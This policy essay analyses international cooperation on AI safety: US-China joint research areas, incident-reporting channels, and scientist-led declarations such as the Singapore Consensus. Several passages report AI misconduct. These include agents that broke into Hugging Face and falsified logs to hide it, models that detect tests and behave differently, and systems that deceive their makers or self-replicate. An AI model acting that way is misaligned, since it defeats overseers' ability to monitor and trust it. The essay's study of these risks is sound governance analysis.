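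An agreement on open-weight releases needs only the countries where someone could train or adapt a dangerous model. Few countries have enough computing power to train frontier models, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the risk from those models, and a hundred more signatures would add little. The list of countries is probably much longer for biological design tools, and both lists will grow as the technology gets cheaper. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to countries with lighter rules. This could add countries that have no AI industry today to the lists.

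Varian shows that when the smallest effort determines the result, a system generally becomes less reliable as more participants with different costs join it. Leaving a country out of the negotiations doesn't stop its developers from releasing a model, so this result is not by itself a reason to keep the group small.

Some weak links are willing to help but lack the means. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, writes that some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help from others. This help was difficult to finance, even though the benefits of eradication were more than 400 times its cost. International donors eventually provided $98 million and the countries where smallpox was endemic $200 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*. A government that signs an AI agreement but has nobody who can assess a model may likewise need money and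 training more than an invitation to another summit.

### A discovery still has to spread

Even if one laboratory can discover a safety method, others must use it. Blomquist and colleagues therefore say that when resources are concentrated on breakthroughs, the results need to be distributed globally. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* argues that an international safety project would eventually need broad membership so that developers and users around the world recognise and act on its research.

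In the numerical example, the largest contribution might be a method worth 9. If the three countries apply it at levels 9, 4 and 1, and harm depends on the least careful country, the result for the world is 1. Smallpox was eradicated long after the vaccine was developed, and only once people had used the vaccine wherever the disease remained.

This is a good reason to involve other countries in spreading a method, but a weaker reason to involve them all in finding it. How many organizations must adopt it also depends on the method. If it makes models safer during training, a few frontier developers can adopt it, and a hospital in Nairobi that uses their models benefits. If it requires hospitals to monitor a model's advice, each hospital needs trained staff and a reason to trust the method. People who helped test it in their own hospitals would probably trust it more.

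### Whether scientists take the politics out

Chatham House argued in 2024 that exchanges led by scientists can depoliticise discussions of AI safety and make them more inclusive. It said that scientists work from evidence and can admit uncertainty more easily than political leaders. One of its examples was a meeting in Beijing that March where Chinese and Western scientists discussed "red lines" for AI. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens a later meeting in Venice to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn of the danger of nuclear weapons.

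Such meetings show that scientists can talk across political divides, but governments may still ignore what they say. The first full edition of Bengio's report came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit, whose statement set no thresholds for severe risk. Scientists can help governments settle technical questions, but they have no special authority to decide how much economic growth to give up for safety or who should pay.

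Chatham House acknowledged that politics also affects scientific venues, as proposals for technical standards have shown, and that some scientists have political biases. A government that has already made a decision can use experts to make that decision look neutral. This is more likely if the government chooses the experts and the question, and can keep unwelcome findings private. Experts are harder to use this way if they begin work before the decision is made and publish whatever they find.

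*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that the UN's scientific panel take on a guiding and coordinating role, including in international science communication. Giving the panel more power could worsen fights over its membership, because governments would have more at stake in who sits on it.

A diverse panel can also give authority to a process that most countries barely influence. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion piece, says that more than two thirds of the UN panel's members come from the Global North or have a nationality that links them to it, and that most studied at elite universities in North America and Europe. Its author once worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where senior officials from developing countries helped make policy in fields where their own countries had few specialists.

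Education and nationality are poor measures of whose interests someone serves, since a degree from Toronto doesn't make a Kenyan scientist a representative of Canada. The piece is more convincing about the support members have at home. According to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Heather Baser found that most developing countries lacked the capacity to take part in negotiations on global public goods or to implement the results. Her study is twenty years old, but a scientist with no colleagues at home to check a draft or run a test still has less to contribute than one with an institute. Podar and colleagues accordingly put AI safety institutes in the Global South first among their objectives and ask richer countries to help build them.

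## What rival countries can study together

The United States and China are home to most of the developers that could release a dangerous frontier model. Each government treats the other's progress in AI as a threat. Even if both want safer AI, either may fear that working on it together would help the other more.

### The security objection

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide this objection into four risks:

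- Joint work may advance what the best AI systems can do, including harmful things.
- It may help a rival catch up.
- It may expose secrets about other sensitive technology. For example, researchers can't estimate how badly AI could damage a country's digital infrastructure without knowing a lot about that infrastructure.
- It may give someone an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software, or using shared computers for another purpose.

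Spying can fall under several of these. An inspector who visits a data centre to check its chips can also observe its security systems.

Advancing AI and helping a rival catch up are separate problems. Suppose two countries' best models score 80 and 70 on some measure of ability. A joint discovery that adds 5 points to each leaves the gap at 10 but makes both models more powerful. If the leader instead shares a method it already uses, only the rival gains 5 points, and the gap halves. A government worried about AI in general would object more to the joint discovery, while one worried about its rival catching up would object more to sharing the method.

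Existing safeguards mostly concern who the partners are and the general subject of their work. Universities check foreign collaborators against sanctions lists and ask about military links. Bucknall and colleagues argue that researchers lack a clear way to judge what cooperation on a specific technology would give away. The NeurIPS rule of March 2026 had this weakness because it depended on an author's employer, regardless of the paper's subject.

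### Safety methods that make AI more useful

Some safety methods also improve performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This can teach the original model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also teaches that model to follow instructions, which makes it a better product.

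Sharing testing techniques can also help a rival improve its models. Testers try to get the best performance out of a model to find out whether it can do something dangerous. They found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built this instruction into some models.

A safety method can also make people more willing to use a system whose abilities haven't changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes worries about reliability and security as among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, and presents this as a reason to fund safety research. But a defence against hijacking would also benefit an army that hesitates to use agents because an enemy might hijack them.

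Other methods do little or nothing to make models better. For example, a technique for confirming how much compute a developer used to train a model doesn't change what the model can do.

### Four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues applied their four risks to four areas in which scientists or governments have begun to cooperate or have proposed to.

| Area | Example | Main worry | Judgement |
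| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security | Less challenging |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments use standards to favour their own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | Someone misuses or sabotages it | More challenging |
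| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Testers reveal techniques or security secrets | More challenging |

**Verification** means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as a developer's claim that it trained a particular model on a particular data set. Finding out what data a model was trained on, by contrast, is an assessment. Verification limits what a rival can learn, because the parties can restrict the checks to facts they have already told each other. Countries are also more likely to trust a verification tool that they helped to build.

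The risks of developing verification tools together depend on the method. A tool built into chips may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and a country could hide a flaw in the tool that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws. The science is also immature. Researchers have used mathematical proofs to check ordinary software for decades, but these methods don't yet work on language models.

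**Protocols** are written procedures and standards, such as thresholds for unacceptable risk or rules for protecting a model's parameters from theft. Bucknall and colleagues also count joint reviews of existing research as protocols. Countries can write down what they all know without revealing anything new. However, governments and companies have used technical standards to serve their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues say that China has made foreign companies operating there follow international telecommunications standards that Chinese companies largely promoted and that favour Chinese companies. The researchers consider such misuse an exception.

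**Infrastructure** includes computers and software for safety research. A shared cluster could support large experiments, but someone could also use it to build a harmful system. Bucknall and colleagues argue that sharing a cluster would make it easier to notice a rival's progress. This applies only to work done on that cluster, and both countries would surely keep private ones. Software for running tests is a safer choice. The British and Singaporean governments have each supported the development of a testing tool, and institutes from several countries have used both tools in a joint exercise.

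**Evaluation** is risky when the tests involve weapons or cyberattacks, because the testers may reveal what they know about them. A good test also lets anyone trying to build a dangerous system measure their progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk, as does research into what makes a test reliable. Multilingual testing, where cooperation has the clearest scientific benefit, is therefore one of the easier kinds to defend on security grounds.

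Bucknall and colleagues assessed only the risks of cooperation in each area, not the benefits, and they don't advise against working on infrastructure or evaluation. Protocols seem safe partly because they contain little new knowledge, so a government that cooperated only on protocols would get limited scientific value. Cooperation on verification would be more valuable, because rivals are unlikely to rely on an agreement that neither can check.

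### Areas of mutual interest

The Singapore Consensus is more optimistic. Citing Bucknall and colleagues, it describes research on managing AI's risks as often "an area of mutual interest", at least where the research doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. Its examples are certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. The first two match areas that Bucknall and colleagues found less challenging, but they found evaluation harder.

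The word "certain" removes some of the disagreement, since Bucknall and colleagues also accept joint work on some evaluations. But Bengio and colleagues prioritize harder tests of cyber capabilities and studies of how much a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, which are the evaluations most likely to involve secrets. A government would also want an exception for military secrets, which are not necessarily intellectual property.

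Bengio and Bucknall contributed to both documents, so the two are not independent. But none of the 22 people who wrote the earlier paper listed a Chinese institution, whereas contributors to the Singapore Consensus came from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and Huawei, among others. Their participation is some evidence that Chinese researchers also see common interests, though it doesn't commit their government to anything.

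### A shared incident report

Suppose the United States and China adopt a common form for reporting serious AI incidents. Each report also gives the system's results on an agreed set of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a practice computer network. If a system with low scores causes serious harm, both countries learn that the tests may have missed something.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows what such a report might contain. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models got into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. The table lists ways the United States could handle each part of a report to China.

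| Information | Value to a rival | Possible rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agents did and how much harm resulted | Low | Share immediately |
| The weakness they used to get in | High until someone fixes it | Share after the repair |
| Test results, as "low", "medium" or "high" | Some, because they show how capable the model is | Share |
| The test tasks and the best ways to prompt the model | High | Keep private, or use public tests |
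| The model's parameters | Very high | Keep private |

The form would not advance AI or give a rival an advantage, but the tests could do both, because a developer can train a model to do better on them and copy the prompts that produced the best results. An early report could also expose a weakness before anyone fixes it, so the table separates the warning from the technical details.

The remaining risk is deliberate harm. If each country tests its own models, neither has to give the other access, but either could report false results. A verifiable audit would let outsiders confirm that reported results are accurate, if researchers can make one work without revealing the tests. Until then, it makes sense to agree on the form and add results from public tests later.

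Agreeing on the form would still take work. Existing incident databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep secret. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

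### What experts in both countries have said

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by scientists, company leaders and officials. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly becomes far more capable, would be catastrophic by default. Bingxing Fang, who directs a network security centre at Guangzhou University, warned that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". A Chinese standards committee told providers of generative AI to be careful with models that can deceive people or can copy or modify themselves.

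In the United States, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a Senate committee in 2023 that highly autonomous systems could be misused or make catastrophic mistakes. Four senators later warned that advanced AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries have signed joint warnings, including those of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. Their collection shows that influential people in both countries take these risks seriously, but not how many do. It also reflects the countries' different definitions of safety, since the Chinese committee's standard lists text that violates "core Socialist values" as a security risk.

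In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more intelligent system, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same month, Xi Jinping called on China and the United States to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. But a shared fear doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation, because each country may conclude that staying ahead is its best protection.

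### The official dialogue of 2026

The US and Chinese governments held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 their officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) calls this the first AI dialogue within those talks.

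Later that month, after Xi visited Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American announcement did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information would be shared, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

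On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he warned against illusions about their differences. By Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, the incident channel is the easier part of this plan, since it depends mainly on agreed procedures. Exchanging test methods is harder, unless officials leave out the most sensitive tests.

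Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced future "joint guardrails" on AI the next day but gave no details of their content or timing. Neither outlet mentions a working session on model testing or an opening date for the incident channel. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

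### Sceptics, advocates and the nuclear comparison

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Bessent goes further, saying that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On this view, even a small transfer of knowledge can be harmful, and a rival has a strong incentive to use safety talks to gain such knowledge.

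Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American joint ventures gave China's technology industry a significant boost. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and its first director later founded a leading Chinese AI company. But in 2015 a team at the laboratory developed residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI research worldwide.

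Advocates reply that refusing to cooperate is also risky, because an accident in one country can harm the other. McGuire himself accepts that talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Advocates can also point out that scientists already work together. In 2017, China overtook the United Kingdom as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although China and the United States still collaborate less on AI as a whole than their size would predict.

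The best precedents for cooperation between rival countries come from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. An accidental nuclear explosion could have started a war that neither country wanted, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. This work helped arms control agreements progress.

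The Open Skies Treaty shows how rivals can limit what they reveal. It allowed members to fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, using only agreed sensors with a fixed level of detail. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight. The United States and Russia have both since left the treaty, which shows that good technical design alone can't sustain an agreement.

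These examples support cooperation on verification more than on safety research in general. Training a model to obey its operators can make it more useful to them, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the explosion bigger. Instruments can also detect a nuclear test from far away, while a developer can copy a model without anyone outside noticing.

The closest match to the nuclear locks would be a technique that stops an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a country could share such a technique if it lowered the risk for everyone and revealed no sensitive information. Sharing it would be much harder to justify if using it required knowing how the model was trained.

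## Declarations and research agendas written by scientists

The American and Chinese governments went more than two years after May 2024 without an official dialogue on AI, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In that period, scientists from the two countries met three times through the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a joint statement each time. Scientists have also agreed on a declaration at the UN, a research agenda in Singapore and a plan for global governance led from Beijing.

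### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, the non-profit now called FAR.AI organised the event with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research centre. The Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, began as a project within FAR.AI and later became an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

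The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the International Dialogues on AI Safety website. American philanthropy pays for much of its work. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the forum, totalling $1,167,513, for its work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. Company employees do sign the statements, however, including ByteDance's head of research in Beijing and an Anthropic researcher in Venice.

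| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
| --- | --- |
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, and one third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers, or enable cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency plans, evidence of safety from developers, and research on verification |
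| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety checks, limits on AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Testing before release, delays for dangerous models, controls on who can use them, and screening of DNA orders |

The organisers describe the participants as leading scientists but don't explain how they choose them. Their website identifies 47 people as signatories of at least one of the first three statements. Seventeen came from Chinese institutions, two from Singapore, and almost all the others from North America or Europe. None listed an institution in India, Africa or Latin America.

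This selection makes sense for preventing dangerous releases of frontier models, but less so for preventing biological misuse, which was half the subject of the London meeting. The London signatories asked governments to pay special attention to regions where weak biosecurity endangers everyone. Scientists who work in those regions would know which laboratories lack equipment or trained staff.

### One third of the research budget

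The signatories at Ditchley Park asked leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance in at least the same proportion. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the full text of their statement.

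ETO estimates that about 2% of AI research articles are about safety, which gives a rough idea of how large this request was. If the other 98 of every 100 articles stayed the same, safety would need 49 articles to reach one third of the total (49 out of 147), nearly 25 times as many as now. Article counts are a poor substitute for budgets and miss most of the work that companies keep private, so the true gap could be much smaller.

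The statement also does not define safety spending. A developer could count its spending on the human feedback that makes its chatbot both safer and more useful, and get closer to one third without doing anything differently. The London signatories again asked governments to fund safety research but did not specify a share.

### From prohibition to damage control

In Beijing, the signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that enable cyberattacks. Two years later, in London, they wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They also wanted trusted defenders to get the models early, so they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*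 (2026) has the full London text in Chinese and English.

At least by the scientists' own account, developers had therefore passed one of the Beijing limits, and the London requests are mostly about containing the consequences. These requests are also easier to carry out than the Beijing limits. A government can require a test before release, but a ban on any system that enables cyberattacks would cover many systems that help programmers find and fix faults.

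The statements have also become more specific about danger. Al-Sibai, in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment*, found the Venice statement clear about remedies but vague about the exact risks and how they might arise. The London signatories named hospitals, water systems and power grids as possible targets, and predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Readers can check that prediction in April 2027, and the result will help them judge how far to trust the group's other warnings.

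The Venice statement went further on enforcement than most AI declarations. According to Gardels, it raised the possibility of tying market access to compliance with global safety standards. This proposal is similar to the trade sanctions that helped the Montreal Protocol work, but no government is required to act on it.

### What followed from the dialogues

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, writes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that unofficial dialogues, including those at Ditchley Park and in Beijing, informed later official negotiations. The dialogues probably had little effect on the first summit, at Bletchley Park. The Ditchley statement came out the day before the summit opened, when governments had presumably settled most of their own text, though participants may have spoken to officials earlier that month.

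The dialogues gave scientists more direct access to decision-makers in China. In Beijing and Shanghai, they presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers report that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but enthusiasm at a meeting is weak evidence that officials will act. The Shanghai statement came out within days of a Chinese action plan on AI governance that contained detailed safety proposals, too close together for one to have had much influence on the other. *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, describes both texts and says it was unclear how China would implement the plan.

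Carnegie Endowment (2025) offers better evidence that such contacts matter. It found that AI safety gained legitimacy as a possible policy priority in China partly because prominent Chinese scientists took part in international forums and publications. Its examples are the Bletchley summit and a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction, so the finding supports international participation by scientists in general more than the dialogues in particular.

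In May 2026, a month after the London meeting, Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. The London signatories had said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The timing alone doesn't show that the scientists persuaded either government, as both also had a growing number of AI incidents to worry about.

The phrase "red lines", for things that AI must never do, was already in the Ditchley statement, and campaigners have since used it outside the dialogues for a separate Global Call for AI Red Lines. The call's *Individual Signatories* page lists Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, and Jie Tang, who signed in Venice, among the initial supporters.

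### The Manhattan Declaration

The declaration at the UN had signatories from more countries, but its requests were more modest. On 26 September 2024, during the General Assembly in New York, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*. Its sponsors were Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a scholar of science and society at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The text names no funder and doesn't explain how the sponsors chose the other 19 signatories, though it invites researchers everywhere to join them.

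Counted by main institution, the initial signatories came from eleven countries:

- eight from the United States
- three from China
- two from Canada
- one each from Finland, India, Israel, Japan, Morocco, New Zealand, Senegal and South Korea

A count by nationality would be different. Carme Artigas, counted here as American because of her Harvard fellowship, is a former Spanish government official. Nobody represented a Latin American institution. The Global Majority had three signatories, or six if China is included.

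The ten points cover global cooperation, the assessment of AI's capabilities and risks, AI as a public good, inclusive participation, open research, work across disciplines, responsible development, support for governance, public engagement, and attention to both present and long-term risks. In five of them, the signatories commit to prioritizing research on alignment and robustness, promoting open science, working across disciplines, providing expertise to governance efforts, and considering future generations.

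The signatories "emphasize the importance" of including researchers regardless of background, location or institution, but inclusion is not one of their five commitments. They do not promise to reserve places for African scientists, pay for their travel or send them a draft. The five commitments have no deadlines or amounts, so it would be hard to show that a signatory had broken one. Someone who already worked on AI safety could honour most of the declaration without doing anything differently.

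A declaration might include a clause that someone could check, such as "Each signatory who organises an international meeting on AI safety will publish how many participants came from each region and how many of them helped draft the result." Complying would take almost no effort, but it would have required some of these signatories to answer questions about invitations that they have left unanswered in their own initiatives.

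GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* notes that several signatories also belonged to the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which had published its final report a week earlier. At least six of the 21 did. The declaration was therefore partly the advisory body's members endorsing their own work. UN member states had agreed to create a scientific panel four days before the signing, so the declaration can't have led to that decision.

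### How scientists drafted the Singapore Consensus

A research agenda can be more useful than a declaration, because a funder or a doctoral student can take a problem from it and start work. Singapore's government has organised two conferences to write one, in April 2025 and May 2026, and presumably paid most of their cost.

A planning committee of eight drafted the first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). Three members worked in the United States, two in China, two in Canada and one in Singapore. They drew on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other sources, including research plans from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British and American governments. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending a conference, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it on 26 April. The final text followed several rounds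 of written and spoken comments and was meant to contain points of broad agreement.

Participants were consulted while the text could still change, unlike most signatories of a summit declaration. But the committee chose the starting point, and no vote is mentioned. A problem missing from the research plans of a few rich countries could enter the agenda only if someone at the conference raised it and the committee accepted it.

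The agenda covers technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out research on policy. The 2026 edition divides the work into four areas:

- **Risk assessment:** finding out how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks.
- **Development:** deciding what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking the result.
- **Control:** watching a system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong.
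- **Societal resilience:** preparing people and institutions for failures that get through, for example by repairing software faster or screening orders for DNA.

Resilience was a subsection of control in the 2025 edition. The contributors moved it because misuse and malfunctions had increased, which suggested prevention alone would not be enough.

They also gave more attention to three problems: misuse, especially for cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent; open-weight models, which they estimated to be three to twelve months behind the best closed ones; and AI that undermines oversight, for instance by recognising a test and behaving differently during it. The last problem is harder to study now that developers use AI to supervise other AI. Before the text was published, The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026)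 reported that alignment would be a new priority. The published text pairs alignment with control as a response to AI that undermines oversight. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

None of the three problems concerns languages or local conditions, where wider participation most clearly benefits the science. The contributors may have thought the three problems were more urgent. But people who mostly work in English and Chinese are also less likely to put the reliability of safety tests in Telugu or Kiswahili near the top of an agenda.

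The 2026 contributors acknowledge that research can solve only part of the problem. They write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods must be backed by stronger incentives. They think the main obstacle to addressing AI-generated images of child abuse is getting companies to adopt common standards. The agenda is not binding, so it does not itself provide these incentives.

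### Who the 2026 contributors are

The 2026 edition reports more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and lists about 120 names. Roughly 30 of them work at institutions in Singapore and just over 20 at institutions in China. Many of the others are from American, British and Canadian organisations.

A quarter of the contributors came from Singapore, a large share for a country of about six million people, but a host's own staff and universities can attend at little expense. India, absent in 2025, had two contributors in 2026, one from its government. The 2025 list included a researcher at the Chilean branch of a French institute, but in 2026 no contributor listed an affiliation with a university or government body in Africa or Latin America.

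The largest change was among companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had staff on both lists. No large Chinese AI company was represented in 2025, but Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei all were a year later. That conference took place only two months after NeurIPS had briefly appeared to bar Huawei's researchers. Because a third country hosted it, the conference could bring together people whom the Californian foundation behind NeurIPS thought it had to keep apart.

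Company scientists know which safety methods work on the largest models, and their laboratories are more likely to use an agenda they helped write. But they also have an interest in what the agenda leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, gained a seat on the committee that steers the project. The 2026 edition still calls for independent outsiders to have secure access to models, which developers have often resisted, so the companies evidently did not remove everything that went against their interests.

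### A plan for a UN-centred system

The fourth initiative, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, is a governance plan from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. It is dated November 2025 and was released again as a preprint a year later. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The other contributors were members of the organisation, experts it invited, and people who supplied material or comments.

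*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists 61 of these contributors. About 50 worked for organisations in mainland China or Hong Kong, including Alibaba, Tencent and the state broadcaster CCTV. The rest included people from Brazil, Germany, Russia, Sri Lanka and the United Kingdom, and one from an Arab technology organisation. None were from an American university or AI developer. All 14 members of the writing group worked at Chinese institutions, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was not among them.

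The writers argue that no country can contain AI risks alone, because data and models cross borders, and that differences in wealth and priorities have fragmented governance. They therefore want a single system centred on the UN that represents all countries and gives them a fair chance to develop and use AI.

To show the urgency, they cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The figures come from an OECD database that relies on news reports, so some of the rise reflects increased news coverage of AI, and the number of harmful events may have grown much less.

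The plan is close to Chinese foreign policy. Its writers criticise export controls as "zero-sum", present a cooperation organisation proposed by China as a contribution to global governance, and use the Chinese government's slogan of "a shared future for humankind". These similarities do not refute the case for the UN, which many other governments also prefer to smaller groups of countries. But an American official would probably read the plan as the Chinese government's position, despite the co-leader from Cambridge.

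The General Assembly decided to create its scientific panel and annual dialogue before the plan appeared, so neither resulted from it. If the UN gave the panel the coordinating role that the plan recommends, that would be a sign of the plan's influence.

### The four initiatives compared

| | International Dialogues | Manhattan Declaration | Singapore Consensus | World Internet Conference plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
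| Convener | Four scientists, later the Safe AI Forum | Bengio and Nelson | Singapore's government | World Internet Conference |
| Money | Mainly American foundations, as far as is known | No funder named | Presumably the host | Presumably the convener |
| People | 47 on the first three statements | 21 initial signatories | About 110 in 2025 and 120 in 2026 | 61 contributors, two leaders and 13 other writers |
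| Global Majority countries outside China | None on the first three statements | India, Morocco, Senegal | Chile in 2025, India in 2026 | Brazil, Sri Lanka |
| Main request | Limits on dangerous AI and proof of safety | Cooperation and inclusive research | Work on listed research problems | A UN-centred system |
| Traceable result | Access to Chinese officials, wider use of "red lines" | None that is specific to it | A second edition, with Chinese companies | None yet |

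The initiatives with the most influential participants are not the ones with the widest geographical range. The dialogues reached senior officials in Beijing but had no signatories from Africa. The Manhattan Declaration had one signatory from Senegal and one from Morocco, but it had little identifiable effect. This is partly because the two had different purposes, and a one-off declaration gives its signatories, whoever they are, nothing to do together afterwards.

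### Whether the same few people sign everything

Some names recur across these lists. Bengio convened the dialogues, sponsored the Manhattan Declaration, helped lead both editions of the Singapore Consensus and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Zeng Yi appears in all four initiatives.

However, only about 30 of the roughly 300 people who took part in the four initiatives joined more than one. This count covers the first three dialogues, the initial Manhattan signatories, both Singapore editions and the World Internet Conference plan. Matching names by hand can miss a few people, but not enough to change this result. Within the dialogues, 27 of the 47 signatories signed only one of the three statements, and 11 signed all three, including three organisers.

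The same people recur much more often among those who decide what a text says. All eight members of the 2025 planning committee in Singapore returned for the 14-member steering committee in 2026, while about 35 of the 120 people on the full 2026 list had contributed the year before. Six of the original eight had also signed at least one of the first three dialogue statements. All four scientists who founded the dialogues sat on the 2026 committee.

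The complaint is mostly wrong about signatures, but it is largely right about drafting. A minister who receives five statements with similar recommendations may take them for five separate judgements, when they largely express the views of one group that has met often. The group may well be right, but its later statements add less evidence than the first.

Consensus texts can also make a field look more united than it is, because people who disagree have little reason to take part. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, is on none of the lists counted here. He thinks recent AI security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk.

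The best defence of inviting the same people is that they learn to trust each other. AI Safety Asia (2026), a Hong Kong organisation that runs such meetings and so has a stake in the argument, says governments can't improvise cooperation during a crisis. It says they need trusted networks and repeated contact beforehand, so that a regulator can check a report by phone before a dispute escalates.

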